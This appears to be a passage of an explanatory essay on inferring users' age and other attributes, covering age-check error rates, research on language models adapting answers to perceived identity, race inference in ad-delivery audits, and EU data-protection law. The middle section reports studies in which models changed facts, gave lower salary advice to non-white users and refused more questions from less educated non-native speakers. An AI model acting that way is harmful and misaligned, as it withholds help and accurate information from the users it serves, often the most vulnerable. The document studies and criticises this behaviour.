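An identity document is a good second check because it doesn't depend on the behaviour that led to the flag. A selfie is a weaker check. According to Geo News' *Australian report questions reliability of age checks before teen social media ban*, a government trial found that estimating age from photos was accurate for people over 19 but uncertain within three years of the cutoff of 16. If the same is true around 18, a selfie is least likely to clear the young adults whom a behavioural model is most likely to flag by mistake.

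Repeated attempts cause the opposite error. eSafety found that some platforms let children retry the same age check until it put them at 16 or over. If a check wrongly passes a particular 15-year-old 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the child has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Real attempts are probably not fully independent, but a different angle or better lighting can change the estimate.

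An adult who appeals must also disclose more than the model was trying to guess. OpenAI's contractor, Persona, deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail from its contractor, Yoti. These protections are sensible, but Fortune notes that many people are uncomfortable giving technology companies a passport or driving licence.

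Some wrongly flagged adults will therefore never appeal, and a company could mistake them for minors. In the example with a million users, 47,500 adults are in teen mode. If 40% of them prove their age, the company learns of 19,000 mistakes. If it assumed everyone else in teen mode was a minor, it would calculate a precision of 79%, but the real figure is 49%. Training the next model on these labels would teach it the same mistakes. The company would also learn nothing from appeals about the 5,000 minors the model missed, because they have no reason to complain.

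### Language models that adjust to the user

A chatbot can infer attributes of its user without an age prediction system. Language models learn from text in which how people write correlates with who they are, so a few sentences can affect what they predict about the writer. These inferences can change the model's answers even though it produces no explicit label or score.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues tested whether a version of Meta's Llama 2 internally represents attributes of its user. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the numbers inside the model as it processed conversations. The probes could often predict the user's age, gender, education and social class.

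A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the researchers also altered the internal numbers to make the model treat the user as, say, younger or richer. The answers changed to match, which shows the model was using the information.

The conversations came from language models playing users, because real conversations labelled with the user's age and income are hard to obtain. The probes may therefore have learned how language models portray poor or elderly people, which may not match how those people write.

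Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, varied the signs of identity in a user's writing and asked language models for help with medical, legal, political, salary and welfare questions. Race, gender and age consistently affected the answers. The models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries for non-white applicants.

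In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested explicit descriptions instead, by putting a short biography of the user before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the user was a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Claude 3 Opus is now old, and newer models may behave differently. The experiment also tested how models use information they are given, not how well they infer it from someone's style.

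Adapting to the user is often helpful, because a ten-year-old and an economist need different explanations of inflation. It becomes a problem when a model changes the facts it gives or whether it answers, since a person's schooling does not change the correct dose of a medicine.

A language model's implicit picture of a user meets the conditions for a valid inference less well than age prediction does. Nobody chose the examples from which the model learned to associate a phrase with a kind of person, so nobody can check whether they were typical. There is no comparison group and no list of flagged users to verify. ChatGPT users can see in their settings whether the service treats them as under 18 and correct it if it is wrong, but they have no equivalent way to find out that an answer was shorter because they wrote like someone without a degree.

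### Accurate for groups, unreliable for individuals

An inference that is wrong about half the people it flags can still measure a group accurately. In the example with 5% minors, the model flagged 92,500 of a million users, or 9.25%. If the company knows the recall and the false positive rate, it can work out the share of minors, *π*:

0.90 × *π* + 0.05 × (1 − *π*) = 0.0925

The solution is *π* = 0.05, which is exactly right. The company can subtract the expected number of mistakes from the total without knowing which people were misclassified, but to treat an individual correctly, it would need to know whether that person was misclassified.

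The same is true of inferred race. Researchers checking whether an advertising platform favours one racial group often don't know users' race. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates it from a person's surname and where they live. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested the method on 100,000 North Carolina voters in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, counting anyone with a probability above 50% as a member of the group. Only half of the people labelled Black were Black, while 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black.

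The labels can still support an audit because the two labelled groups differ greatly in racial make-up. Auditors target the same audience with a neutral ad and a second ad at the same time, then compare who sees each. Suppose the neutral ad reaches 10% of the audience, while a job ad reaches 8% of Black users and 12% of everyone else. The table shows who sees the job ad in an audience of 20,000, split evenly between the two groups, using the error rates from North Carolina.

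| How the auditor knows race | Viewers in the "Black" half | Viewers in the "white" half | "Black" share of viewers | Gap from the neutral ad's 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 800 | 1,200 | 40% | 10 points |
| Inferred race | 1,001 | 1,142 | 46.7% | 3.3 points |

Errors in inferring race have hidden two thirds of the skew. About half of the people labelled Black are not Black, and the platform shows them the ad more often, which partly makes up for the Black users who don't see it. Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this kind of error always makes a skew look smaller and can't create one where none exists.

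Auditors can correct for the error if they know how common it is. The "Black" half of the audience contains about 4,973 Black people and 5,027 others, and the "white" half contains 1,440 Black people and 8,560 others. With *a* for the share of Black users who see the ad and *b* for the share of everyone else,

4,973*a* + 5,027*b* = 1,001
1,440*a* + 8,560*b* = 1,142

The solution is *a* = 8% and *b* = 12%, the true rates. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected method missed skews that the corrected method found, including one where the ad reached Black users at about 74% of the normal rate and other users at about 126%. Larger audiences reduced the problem. So did labelling only people with a higher probability of belonging to one group, although this leaves out many people whose names are common in several groups.

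The proof assumes that the platform treats a mislabelled person the same as anyone else of their true race, which may be false. A Black voter whom BISG labels white probably lives in a mostly white area, and so may see different ads from other Black voters. Imana and colleagues cite research on Uber users in which errors in inferred race made disparities look larger in some cases and smaller in others, though the direction of the disparity was still useful. Auditors need to measure the error rates in the place they are auditing, since names and neighbourhoods vary.

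This matters for Meta's Variance Reduction System, which has to keep differences in housing ad delivery by estimated race within set limits. It uses BISG with the same 50% threshold, and Imana and colleagues could not tell whether it corrects for BISG's errors. If it doesn't, some ads that appear to meet the limit may exceed it. Because their method differs from Meta's, they call for closer examination rather than claiming a breach.

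### What a developer would have to measure

A company that predicts age could measure its errors by inviting a random sample of accounts, including ones with low scores, to verify their age. If 5% of accounts belong to minors, a sample of 10,000 would include about 500 minors' accounts, enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about three percentage points. The sample would also give the false positive rate for adults and the actual share of accounts that belong to minors.

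The company would have to ask 9,500 adults for evidence of their age, and minors who had lied would be the most likely to refuse. It could pay people to take part and report how many declined. If 100 of the 500 minors refused and the model had missed all of them, a recall of 90% among the 400 who took part would be 72% among all 500.

The company should publish the results for each year of age near the cutoff, because the average is a poor guide to how well the model works for 18-year-olds. It should also break the results down by sex, language and country, and repeat the test after launch, since teenagers will learn which habits lead to a flag. It should report how many flagged people appealed, how many succeeded and how long they waited. Users also need to know whether the company uses the predicted age for anything else, such as advertising. OpenAI states that it doesn't show ads to accounts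 in teen mode.

To test how a chatbot's implicit picture of its users affects its answers, the developer can ask the same question many times in different dialects and with different hints about the user, then publish how often the facts, refusals and recommendations change. This doesn't require anyone's personal data. The developer also doesn't have to decide what the model "believes" about a user, because the test measures the effect on the answer.

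### Sensitive inferences in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data revealing certain attributes, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age. A company may process such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent.

In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the CJEU ruled that the protection for sensitive data extends to information that can be inferred. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing this name amounted to processing sensitive data because the name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation.

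Two later judgments made the rule stricter. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, C-252/21, the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company wanted to obtain it, so even a wrong guess about someone's religion can be unlawful. In October 2024, in case C-21/23, the Court ruled that an order for medicine from an online pharmacy is health data, even if it is only probable that the medicine is for the customer.

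None of these judgments gives a minimum probability. A surname is some evidence of ethnic origin, and a supermarket order is some evidence of health, so a very broad reading would make almost all personal data sensitive. A narrow reading would let a company infer someone's illness and escape the rule by calling the result a score. A lookalike list of diabetics seems fairly clearly sensitive, because its purpose is to identify people who probably have diabetes. The answer is less clear for a model that estimates age, which is not itself sensitive, from the topics of people's conversations, some of which will be about their health.

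The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR left this broad definition in place. It added an exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system's training data despite efforts to remove it.

The rule also makes audits harder. An auditor who estimates race from surnames to check for discrimination is inferring sensitive data, which Imana and colleagues note may require consent where the GDPR applies. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but this exception doesn't clearly cover an outside researcher who audits a platform by buying ads.

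The AI Act separately bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The ban covers a model that guesses a man's sexuality from his face, but only the GDPR restricts one that guesses it from his Facebook likes.
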